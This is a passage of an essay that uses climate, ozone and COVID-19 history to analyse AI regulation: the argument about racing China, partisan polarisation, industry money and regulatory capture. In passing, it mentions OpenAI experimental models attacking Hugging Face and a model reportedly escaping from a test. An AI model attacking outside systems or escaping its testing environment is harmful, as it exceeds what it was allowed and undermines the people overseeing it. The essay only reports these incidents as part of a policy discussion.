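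The cost of a single policy can vary just as much. *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Gillingham and Stock, 2018) gives estimates from −$18 to $312 a ton for blending corn ethanol into petrol. The negative figure applies to small amounts of ethanol, which replace more expensive additives. The high figure comes from the subsidy that fuel companies received in 2017.

Gillingham and Stock also argue that a policy that looks wasteful today can be worthwhile if it makes a technology cheaper for everyone later. Their best example is solar panels. Through early subsidies, Germany and other countries paid very high prices for each ton of emissions avoided, but they created a market in which manufacturers, mostly Chinese, learned to make panels for about a tenth of the earlier price. People can use this argument to justify almost any expensive policy in advance, because nobody knows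 which technologies will get cheaper. Ethanol from grasses and farm waste had similar backing, but was never produced on a large scale.

Nuclear power is the critics' most serious example, because precaution may have led to deaths. Coal causes several hundred times as many deaths per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. When Germany began closing its reactors, coal plants supplied much of the missing electricity. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

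Safety rules are only part of the reason that America stopped building reactors. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as supervising labour. They also found that safety regulation explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. The effects of soft factors and regulation are hard to separate, since a rule that changes halfway through construction also leaves workers idle. Nuclear power's excellent safety record doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary, because some of them may have prevented accidents.

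The nuclear case still shows how an AI regulator could become too cautious. The public blames a regulator for a reactor that melts down, but not for deaths from a coal plant that runs in place of a reactor. An AI regulator would face the same incentive, because nobody would blame it if its restrictions kept researchers from discovering a medicine. One remedy is to make the regulator publish an estimate of what the public loses from each restriction, including delayed benefits.

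Market forces have also cut American emissions more than most environmental rules have. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, in *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors*, attribute 92% of the fall in American coal production between 2008 and 2016 to natural gas becoming cheaper relative to coal, and 6% to environmental regulation. Shipman (2018), in *Natural gas prices, not 'war on coal,' were key*, describes another study with a similar finding about coal's share of electricity, though it found that wind power, which had federal tax credits, also contributed. Treaties achieved even less than environmental rules. The United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions limits for rich countries, but its emissions later fell. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011.

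Gas displaced coal because it saved power companies money. AI safety would spread just as easily if the safest way to build a model were also the cheapest or made the most useful product. Safety sometimes does make a product more useful, since customers don't want a program that deletes their files. Precautions against rare disasters are less likely to spread this way, because they cost a company money every year and usually bring it nothing in return.

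### Byrd-Hagel and the race with China

Even an inexpensive and effective climate rule can cost a country more than it gains if it acts alone. Suppose that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer a tenth of that damage spends $50 to gain $20. If ten such countries each avoid a ton, each pays $50 and gains $200, but each would do even better by letting the other nine pay. Some of the benefit may also be lost if, for example, a steel mill moves to a country without a carbon price.

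The US Senate made this objection in July 1997, five months before countries agreed on the Kyoto Protocol. It voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any agreement that would limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto exempted developing countries, and President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

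The senators were right about China's emissions, which overtook those of the United States within about ten years and are now more than twice as large. But America's refusal did not get China to join either. China accepted a date for its emissions to peak only in 2014, when Presidents Obama and Xi announced targets together. It has also restricted some emitters on its own. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found that China's regional trading schemes had cut emissions by about 13%, more than the average scheme elsewhere.

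Trump's argument that an AI slowdown would squander America's lead over China resembles the Senate's. However, a country suffers only part of the damage from its own carbon dioxide, whereas every country would suffer fully from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. Self-interest would therefore be reason enough for a country to show restraint, provided that its restraint reduced the danger.

Whether an American halt would reduce the danger depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and Chinese developers each have a separate 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is just under 10%, and an American halt would cut it to 5%. Now suppose that only the first developer to build a superintelligent system can cause the catastrophe, and that the chance is 5% if an American developer is first and 8% if a Chinese developer is. An American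 halt that let a Chinese developer get there first would then increase the danger and give up America's lead. The argument about China is therefore strong against a unilateral halt if the race has one decisive winner, but much weaker against rules for accidents that any laboratory can cause. A rule that kept OpenAI's experimental models from attacking Hugging Face would have been worth having whatever Chinese laboratories were doing.

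The argument also depends on how much a rule would shorten the American lead. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A two-year halt would probably end that lead, but a few weeks of testing before release would not, especially if research continued in the meantime. Since 2023, China has itself required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, though its rules mostly concern political content.

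Byrd and Hagel were open to limits on emissions and named the commitment they wanted from developing countries, which gave American diplomats something to negotiate for. A politician who cites China as a reason to oppose every AI rule, without saying what China would have to agree to, has a weaker case than they did.

### The ozone treaty and frontier AI

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to restrict CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. Ronald Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has almost ended. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. People who want an AI treaty often cite this success. The treaty's success depended on conditions that were mostly absent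 from the climate negotiations, and only some of them hold for frontier AI.

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Frontier AI is more like CFCs than carbon dioxide in this respect, since only a few companies build it. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

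But this advantage is shrinking. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. Chinese companies also publish the best models that anyone can download. Closing chemical plants stopped the supply of new CFCs, which refrigerator factories needed every year. But a model needs training only once, and then anyone with the files and enough computers can run it, so a treaty could limit future models but not recall those already released.

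**Substitutes.** In 1986 manufacturers had no commercial way to make the coolant HFC-134a, according to research that Harrington and colleagues cite, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. The threat of limits had given chemical companies a reason to develop it. Limits on AI might prompt a similar search, and for some tasks a narrow system, such as one that only predicts the shapes of proteins, can already replace a general model. But AI does not meet this condition, because chemists in 1986 knew which compounds to try, while nobody has a proven design for a model as capable as the best ones and certain to stay under control.

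**Trade penalties.** The Montreal Protocol barred its members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from buying products that contained them. Countries that stayed out lost customers, which removed much of the advantage of letting others pay for the phase-out. Advanced chips could give similar leverage, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. But those restrictions aim to slow China down and do not lapse if it adopts safety rules, so they give it no reason to join an agreement. They also encourage China to build its own chips, which weakens the leverage. In December 2025 Trump used the leverage to raise money, saying he would let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful chips in return for a quarter of the revenue.

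**Industry support.** Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, opposed limits for years before supporting them. Harrington and colleagues suggest it did so because it held patents on several promising substitutes and might gain customers from a phase-out. David Strom similarly suspects that AI companies want rules to shut out rivals. Whatever Du Pont's motive, the damage to the ozone layer was real, and the treaty needed the company's cooperation. AI companies are more divided. Some of their leaders have called for a slowdown, while some companies have paid for attacks on safety advocates. They also have less to gain than Du Pont did, because a company that stops building more powerful models has no patented substitute to sell.

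Governments have so far signed declarations about AI instead of setting limits on it. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a nonbinding statement which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed another statement on November 9. The signatories, which did not include the United States or China, promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk.

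A weak declaration can be a first step. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, but further ozone negotiations produced binding limits two years later. By then, though, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, was pushing for a treaty.

Governments could also check whether others were complying. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there acted, and emissions fell again. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, but the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and need chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could look for both as long as training a frontier model takes that much equipment.

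## Historical studies of how the two issues became partisan

The Senate approved the ozone treaty in 1988 without a dissenting vote, and for a few years action on climate change seemed likely to win similar support. Ronald Reagan's administration helped create the IPCC. Margaret Thatcher called for a global climate treaty in a speech to the United Nations in 1989. Dykstra recalls in *Museum pieces* that George H. W. Bush ran for president in 1988 promising to be "the environmental president". In 1992 Bush signed the UN's first climate treaty, which set no binding limits on emissions. The Senate approved it without recording how each member voted, as it usually does when nobody expects a close result.

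Voters had also been converging. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more environmental spending, but that gap had closed by the end of the 1980s, according to survey data in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (Heninger, 2024).

### How Congress divided over the environment

The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, scores members of Congress by how often they vote its way on environmental bills. These are the parties' scores in the House of Representatives:

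| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 54% | 37% | 17 points |
| 2000 | 77% | 17% | 60 points |
| 2016 | 94% | 5% | 89 points |
| 2019 | 95% | 13% | 82 points |

The 2016 scores come from Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says*, and the others from Environmental Health News. The league chooses which votes to count, and as a campaign group it has reason to choose votes that separate its friends from its opponents, so the scores may exaggerate the gap between the parties. But the change since 1980 is far too large to result from that choice. That year, Newt Gingrich, later the Republican Speaker of the House, scored 50%, and Al Gore scored 35%.

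Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, finds that party affiliation has mattered more and more to these scores since the late 1970s. Congress was therefore dividing over the environment while voters were still converging, a decade before climate change became a major issue. Part of the early change probably came from Republicans winning seats that conservative Southern Democrats had held.

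Several fights in the 1990s then made climate change itself a partisan issue. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. Because it taxed energy instead of carbon, it would have applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide. The administration exempted one industry after another and settled for a small petrol tax. Republicans campaigned against the energy tax in 1994 and won the House for the first time in 40 years, though Clinton's health plan and gun laws also cost the Democrats votes.

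In 1997 the Clinton administration ran a media campaign for the Kyoto Protocol. According to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, overall support for action was the same in polls taken before and after the campaign, but only because strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

The parties were still not fully divided on climate change in 2008. Both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, wanted to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Gingrich appeared with Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, in an advertisement calling for action on climate change, which he later disowned. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap emissions with eight Republican votes. Egan and Mullin (2023) point out in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that more than one in six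 Democrats voted against it. The bill died in the Senate. The next year Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin. When Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022, no Republican voted for it.

### Doubt paid for by industry

In *Merchants of Doubt*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame a long campaign to make settled science look unsettled. They use tobacco company archives and the papers of those involved to follow a few physicists from one dispute to the next. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1984 he and two colleagues founded the Marshall Institute to defend Reagan's missile defence plan, and within a few years they were using the institute to dispute global warming.

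Oreskes and Conway think the physicists were motivated less by money than by opposition to communism, which they had spent their careers fighting. They saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. Their motive was similar to Roger Bate's fear of emergency powers. Such a fear of government can be sincere, but it is not evidence about the climate either way.

Industry's role is easier to document. Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in the early 2000s. In 1998 a group that included Exxon and Chevron staff drafted a plan for the American Petroleum Institute. The plan's definition of victory included getting average citizens to recognise "uncertainties in climate science".

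Exxon's public statements also differed from its private ones. In a 2017 paper, Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes compared 187 of the company's documents. Of those that took a position, about 80% of the internal documents accepted that people were warming the planet. Only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* did, and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that many of these pieces came from Mobil, a separate company until 1999. The objection is fair for the early pieces, but ExxonMobil continued to run similar ones after the merger.

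*Obstructing action* (Climate Social Science Network, 2021) summarises a study by the sociologist Robert Brulle, Loredana Loy and others of organisations that oppose climate action. The organisations' yearly funding rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, and the researchers could not identify the donors of 74% of the contributions over that period. These figures cover the organisations' whole income, and many of them also work on taxes, schools or foreign policy, though people often quote the figures as the budget for climate denial. The series starts in 2003, when the parties in Congress were already some 60 points apart, so it can help to explain why the division lasted but not why it began.

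The timing also counts against this explanation. *Climate change denial skepticism a review of the literature* traces organised denial to conservative groups and energy companies in the mid-twentieth century. If denial existed for decades while both parties supported environmental laws, something else must have made Republicans receptive to it in the 1990s. Conservative think tanks published only a few sceptical documents a year until about 1996, after the Republicans had won Congress. So Republican politicians may have created a demand for scepticism that the think tanks then met.

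### Democratic leaders and the Republican reaction

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became sceptical of climate change largely in reaction to hearing Democrats talk about it. A voter who distrusts Al Gore and sees him in the news warning about global warming has a reason to doubt it, even if they have never read anything from an oil company.

To test this, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a single measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They used software to classify the messages in news coverage over the same period. Changes in scepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, both among Republicans and in the whole population. In an earlier paper, they had found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate coverage more often than Republicans and with a more consistent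 message. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans.

The analysis of news and polls can't fully separate the effect of who was speaking from the effect of what they said. Democrats talk most about climate change when they are proposing something costly, so Republican voters could have been reacting to the proposal. The cap on emissions passed the House during a deep recession, when people of all parties had other worries. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a computer analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that what members say about the climate shifts with news stories and outside events. An event that changes both the speeches and the polls will make it look as though one caused the other.

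Michael Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) provides better evidence that leaders of some kind were responsible. It compares two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more doubtful about global warming, but following the news made no difference to what they thought about evolution. If general distrust of science were the cause, the same pattern should have appeared for evolution. The comparison doesn't show whether the conservatives were following their own leaders or reacting against the other side's.

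The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, published an essay by Merkley and Stecula with a reply by the climate campaigner George Marshall. The exchange includes the counter-argument that denial succeeds because it tells a better story, and that a confident performer persuades more people than a nervous scientist "who cannot speak without caveats and uncertainties". This can be true even if voters adopt doubts because they distrust the messenger, since someone still has to supply those doubts.

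### The environmental movement's choice of allies

Jeffrey Heninger studied the same history for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. As a congressman, Gore led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Heninger thinks the environmentalists and climate scientists who worked with Gore made a mistake by not also finding a Republican of similar standing to work with. In his view, congressional Republicans and most conservative think tanks were still open to persuasion in the early 1990s. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his report, adds that neglecting Republicans gave fossil-fuel companies the chance to ally with them.

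His best evidence comes from other countries. In a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries, seven had no significant difference between left and right on climate change, and the American difference was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea have bitter party politics but little division on the subject. Dislike of regulation doesn't explain the American case well, because Reagan's Republican Party disliked regulation and still supported the ozone treaty.

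Heninger also quotes Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, who said that even if the theory of global warming was wrong, acting on it would mean conserving energy, so "we will be doing the right thing anyway in terms of economic policy". This remark is relevant to the critics' claim that fear is a pretext, because a Republican who opposed that economic policy could reasonably conclude that some Democrats would want it whether or not the planet was warming.

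*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a mock referee's report posted on LessWrong, recommends rejection. The reviewer found almost no evidence that environmental groups had ignored Republicans, or that any particular approach to them would have worked, and complained that Heninger seemed to think the movement could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The Sierra Club had also endorsed the Democrat Walter Mondale in 1984, which complicates Heninger's claim that its endorsement of Clinton in 1992 was a departure from its usual neutrality.

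The reviewer's alternative explanation is a clash of interests. On this account, oil and coal companies were powerful enough to win over a major party, but had little reason to try until the 1990s, when governments first proposed rules that would seriously reduce their profits. Egan and Mullin provide some support for this, since Republican voters are more likely to live and work in places that depend on carbon-intensive industries. Australia and Canada also fit the explanation. Both export a lot of fossil fuel, and in both the main conservative party has fought elections against carbon taxes, even though American campaigners did not decide political alliances there.

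Until recently, Britain fit Heninger's account better. In 2008 almost every Conservative MP who voted supported the law that set binding limits on British emissions. In October 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Conservative support for such limits lasted much longer than in America, but it depended on the continued backing of the party's leaders.

In all of these explanations, voters mostly followed leaders. The explanations differ on what would have happened if Democrats had said less. If industry and its allies were the main cause, their doubts would have reached Republican voters anyway. Fewer voters would have become hostile if Merkley and Stecula are right and Democrats had been quieter or Republican advocates more prominent. The dates suggest that both causes contributed but the clash of interests came first, because the parties in Congress were separating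 before Gore was famous. His prominence then made it easy for Republican voters to tell which side was theirs.

### Weeks instead of decades

COVID-19 divided Americans far faster than climate change did. On February 28, 2020, when the United States had recorded only a few dozen cases, Trump told a rally that Democrats were politicising the virus and called this "their new hoax". He was describing their criticism of him, though many reports said he had called the virus itself a hoax. In mid-March he declared a national emergency and asked everyone to avoid gatherings for 15 days. Ohio's Republican governor was the first to close schools statewide, and on March 25 the Senate passed a relief bill of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. This cooperation lasted only a few weeks. On April 17 Trump tweeted calls to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which all had Democratic governors and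 stay-at-home orders.

Researchers who used social media posts to date the start of the division found different dates because they studied different people. Jon Green and colleagues (2020) tested how accurately a computer could guess a member of Congress's party from the text of a tweet about the pandemic. The guesses were most accurate in mid-February, when Democrats were writing about public health and workers and Republicans about China and businesses. So members of Congress were already discussing the pandemic along party lines before most Americans knew anyone who was ill.

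In *Political Partisanship and Anti-Science Attitudes in Online Discussions about Covid-19*, Rao, Morstatter and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary users through 27 million American tweets posted from January 21 to May 1. They classified people by the websites they linked to and the accounts they retweeted. Users had already divided along political lines, with hardliners on both sides more likely to share anti-science material, but the division did not grow over those months. Activity increased among moderate users who shared scientific sources. People who post links about politics are unusual, so these results may not apply to everyone else.

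The hostility came later, according to *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2025), which used 38.4 million tweets about climate change and a Google program that estimates how likely a reader is to find a message rude or disrespectful. From March to May 2020, climate tweets that also mentioned COVID-19 were no ruder than other climate tweets, with a score of about 0.1 for both. From June, the tweets that mentioned COVID-19 became much ruder, and those that also mentioned Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, were ruder still. The abuse came from both camps, with some users calling climate scientists frauds like Fauci and others attacking Republicans for ignoring the virus as they had ignored global warming.

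Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that hostility spread between the climate change and COVID-19 debates along a division that predated the pandemic, over distrust of international organisations and elites. Their evidence is a correlation, and angry people may simply bring up more grievances. But the pattern also held among tweets from the same account, so it does not come only from a hostile minority who discussed both subjects.

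Once COVID-19 had become a partisan issue, even Trump, who had helped to make it one, could not easily change his supporters' minds. His administration had paid for the rapid development of vaccines, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed. Jacob Wallace and colleagues later found that, once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate in Florida and Ohio was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats.

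### Countries where the parties did not divide

Strict COVID-19 rules did not always divide political parties. Denmark was among the first countries in Europe to close its schools, and its parliament passed the emergency law unanimously. In Portugal, the leader of the opposition wished the prime minister luck, "because your luck is our luck". Merkley and other colleagues examined what Canadian members of Parliament wrote on Twitter in the spring of 2020 and found no member of any party playing down the virus. The Canadian public's views of the danger also differed little by party. In Brazil, by contrast, President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the disease as a "little flu", and support for restrictions came to depend heavily on what people thought of him.

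These cases are stronger evidence than anything in the American record that politicians' behaviour caused the partisan divide, because the virus was the same everywhere and the rules were often stricter where parties agreed. The agreement did not always last. In early 2022 truck drivers blockaded central Ottawa over vaccine rules, and Pierre Poilievre, who supported them, became the Conservatives' leader that September. Canadian parties had agreed about an emergency that everyone expected to be short, but they stopped agreeing when the question became what the government could require of people indefinitely. Rules on frontier AI would also apply indefinitely.

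### Party lines on AI

Early party divisions over AI policy were smaller than critics of regulation might expect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed city, county and town officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. By the second survey, a majority of Republican officials also supported government regulation, which was some sign that the parties were converging. The second survey came three years before Trump's posts, so it doesn't show where Republican officials stand now.

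Whether legislators vote along party lines seems to depend on a bill's content. Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues (2024) studied state AI legislation and found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support consumer protection bills. Disputes over those bills resemble older ones over business regulation. Bills about catastrophe have divided legislators differently. In 2024, California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Pelosi opposed it, Elon Musk supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it, then signed a milder law the next year. Texas and Utah, which Republicans control, have also passed AI laws.

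The votes in Congress so far are hard to interpret. In May 2025, the House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws by one vote. Every Democrat who voted opposed the bill, but it also covered taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had. Seventeen Republican governors then asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

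The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium united senators who wanted strong AI rules with senators who wanted to protect their states' powers. They agreed only on what they opposed. The same was true of supporters of the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which passed unanimously when the parties were already well apart on the environment.

Sponsorship may since have become less balanced between the parties. The July FRONTIER Act had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, but by December its Republican co-author had not joined the revised version. One bill is too little to establish a trend, and some Republicans have their own safety bills. Still, a partisan division would appear early in sponsorship.

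Trump has also told Republicans which side he thinks is theirs. On September 14 he wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu observed that Trump had described a complicated debate in the language of hoaxes and traitors he uses for his own grievances, and had grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The research on climate tweets suggests that hostility over those older subjects could spread to AI once people connect them.

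Merkley and Stecula argue that Democrats became the most visible people warning about climate change, and Republicans reacted against them. The warnings about AI came from scientists and company executives, and the most prominent partisan in the debate is a Republican who rejects those warnings. If people react against the other party's leaders, his posts could make Democrats more supportive of regulation as well as making Republicans warier of it.

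Party conflict over AI may also come to center on jobs rather than human extinction. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studies what parties in 33 parliaments say about AI and work. It separates whether parties see AI as a threat or an opportunity from the remedies they propose, which range from restriction to investment, training and compensation for workers. Its premise is that AI is already becoming "a new arena of party conflict". Jobs fit the existing division between left and right much more easily than human extinction does, and Bernie Sanders has made job losses one of his main themes.

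Conflicting interests may explain the partisan divide on climate, but in AI they don't yet follow party lines. Oil and coal jobs are concentrated in Republican areas. Most AI company employees are in heavily Democratic cities, but several of the industry's richest investors support Trump. Voters of both parties have objected to new data centres near their homes.

### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and their investors have supported candidates of both parties, whereas the oil and gas industry was giving more than four-fifths of its political donations to Republicans by the mid-2010s. Leading the Future, the largest of the AI industry's super PACs, backs Democrats and Republicans who want a single national policy instead of separate state laws. It started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president,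 Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta set up separate groups for state elections.

Supporters of AI safeguards copied the method. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour safeguards and has one super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm in February 2026.

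Spending on both parties gives politicians in each a reason to stay friendly to the industry, and may delay a partisan division. It could also hide the money's purpose. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which some of the same strategists ran, spent more than $130 million in the 2024 cycle, much of it on advertisements that never mentioned cryptocurrency. Voters learn nothing about AI from an advertisement about immigration, but legislators who know who paid for it may still avoid regulating AI.

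### Testing claims about motive

Campaigners for AI rules sometimes compare AI companies with Exxon, while David Strom and other critics think warnings about AI risk are a sales pitch or a bid for control. Historians were able to compare Exxon's private documents with its public statements. Some similar evidence exists for OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' emails public.

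Those emails mostly match what the founders said in public. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In his emails to Musk that spring, he expressed the same fear and proposed building the technology before Google did. He gave this warning before he had a product, which counts against the idea that he invented the danger to sell one. But the emails also contain a long quarrel over who would control the company, and people can sincerely fear a technology while wanting to own it. In 2017 two of the other founders told Musk they worried he could end up with absolute control over a very powerful AI.

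Founders who warned sincerely about AI early on may be less candid later. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling investors that the model is powerful, and a company with billions in revenue has more to lose from an honest warning than a founder writing a blog. Outsiders can check specific statements, such as a report that a model escaped from a test, but they can't check how worried an executive really is.

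Philanthropic money deserves the same scrutiny as industry money. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Conservatives have a point when they object that oil companies' influence is treated as sinister and philanthropic influence like this as public service. The clearest difference is that Open Philanthropy listed most of its grants on its website, whereas Brulle could not identify the source of three-quarters of the money he studied. But the safety side is not consistently more transparent. Leading the Future must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, while the nonprofit that received Anthropic's $20 million does not have to name all of its own.

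### Regulatory capture and the slowdown lawsuit

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm that provided much of Leading the Future's money, applied a version of this idea to AI in 2023. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. Andreessen compared sincere safety advocates to the Baptists and the heads of AI companies to the bootleggers.

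The leading companies' record on SB 1047 does not fit this theory well. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Andreessen's firm, which also opposed the bill, invests in start-ups and so has its own interest in calling regulation a cartel.

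The record better fits a subtler kind of capture, in which companies may ask for regulation in general and then work to weaken the particular rules. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act while Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. The bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, which one journalist described as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could be another example. This kind of capture gives the public too little regulation, so it supports having someone other than the companies write the rules rather than having no rules.

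On September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, and Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

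The subscribers will need more than similar statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by companies can't support such a case without facts that suggest an actual agreement. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law without breaking antitrust rules, even if the law would hurt their rivals. If the executives only called for regulation, they probably did nothing illegal, whatever their motives.

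A private deal to slow down would be riskier for AI companies, even with good intentions. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that its members had to refuse competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. The Court rejected the argument because it is up to Congress to decide whether competition itself is dangerous. So an AI company that fears the race can't safely agree with its rivals to slow down. It can slow down alone and risk losing customers, or ask for a law that binds every company and be accused of regulatory capture.

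## Surveys of partisan opinion on climate, COVID-19 and AI

Votes in Congress and campaign donations show what politicians and companies want. Voters may disagree with their party's leaders or never hear from them, so measuring how far a partisan gap extends into the public requires surveys.

Pollsters can make the same partisan division look large or small by changing the question. In March 2018, for example, Gallup found that 86% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring, a gap of 44 points. In the same survey, 69% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said that the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming, a gap of 65 points. The best evidence that a division is growing therefore comes from asking the same question repeatedly. The parties can also agree that a risk is real but disagree about whether the government should act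 or whom to trust to manage it.

### Climate change in Gallup's surveys

Gallup has asked Americans since the late 1990s when the effects of global warming will begin. At first, Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. In a 2011 paper, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed ten yearly surveys, from 2001 to 2010. Over that period, the share who said the effects had already begun rose from 60% to 70% among Democrats and fell from 49% to 29% among Republicans. The gap grew from 11 points to 41, and the fall among Republicans accounted for two-thirds of that growth.

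By 2018 the figures were 82% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans. Republicans had become slightly more convinced since 2010, but the increase was larger among Democrats, so the gap was still growing.

McCright and Dunlap also found that Democrats with more schooling were more likely to accept the scientific consensus, but that this effect was weaker or reversed among Republicans. This result fits better with the idea that people who follow politics learn which position belongs to their side than with the idea that the partisan gap comes from ignorance. If ignorance were the cause, the gap should have been smallest among the best educated.

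Democrats and Republicans sometimes disagreed much less about remedies than about the science. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, about nine in ten supporters of each party favoured planting a trillion trees to absorb carbon, and 89% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans favoured taxing companies for their emissions. A larger share of Republicans supported this tax than had told Gallup in 2018 that the effects of warming had begun. But no Republican legislator voted for the climate law of 2022.

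People were most divided over trust in climate scientists. In a 2016 Pew survey, 70% of liberal Democrats trusted them a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. These groups are the two ends of the political spectrum, so the gap between them is larger than the gap between the parties as a whole.

### COVID-19 opinion, behaviour and deaths

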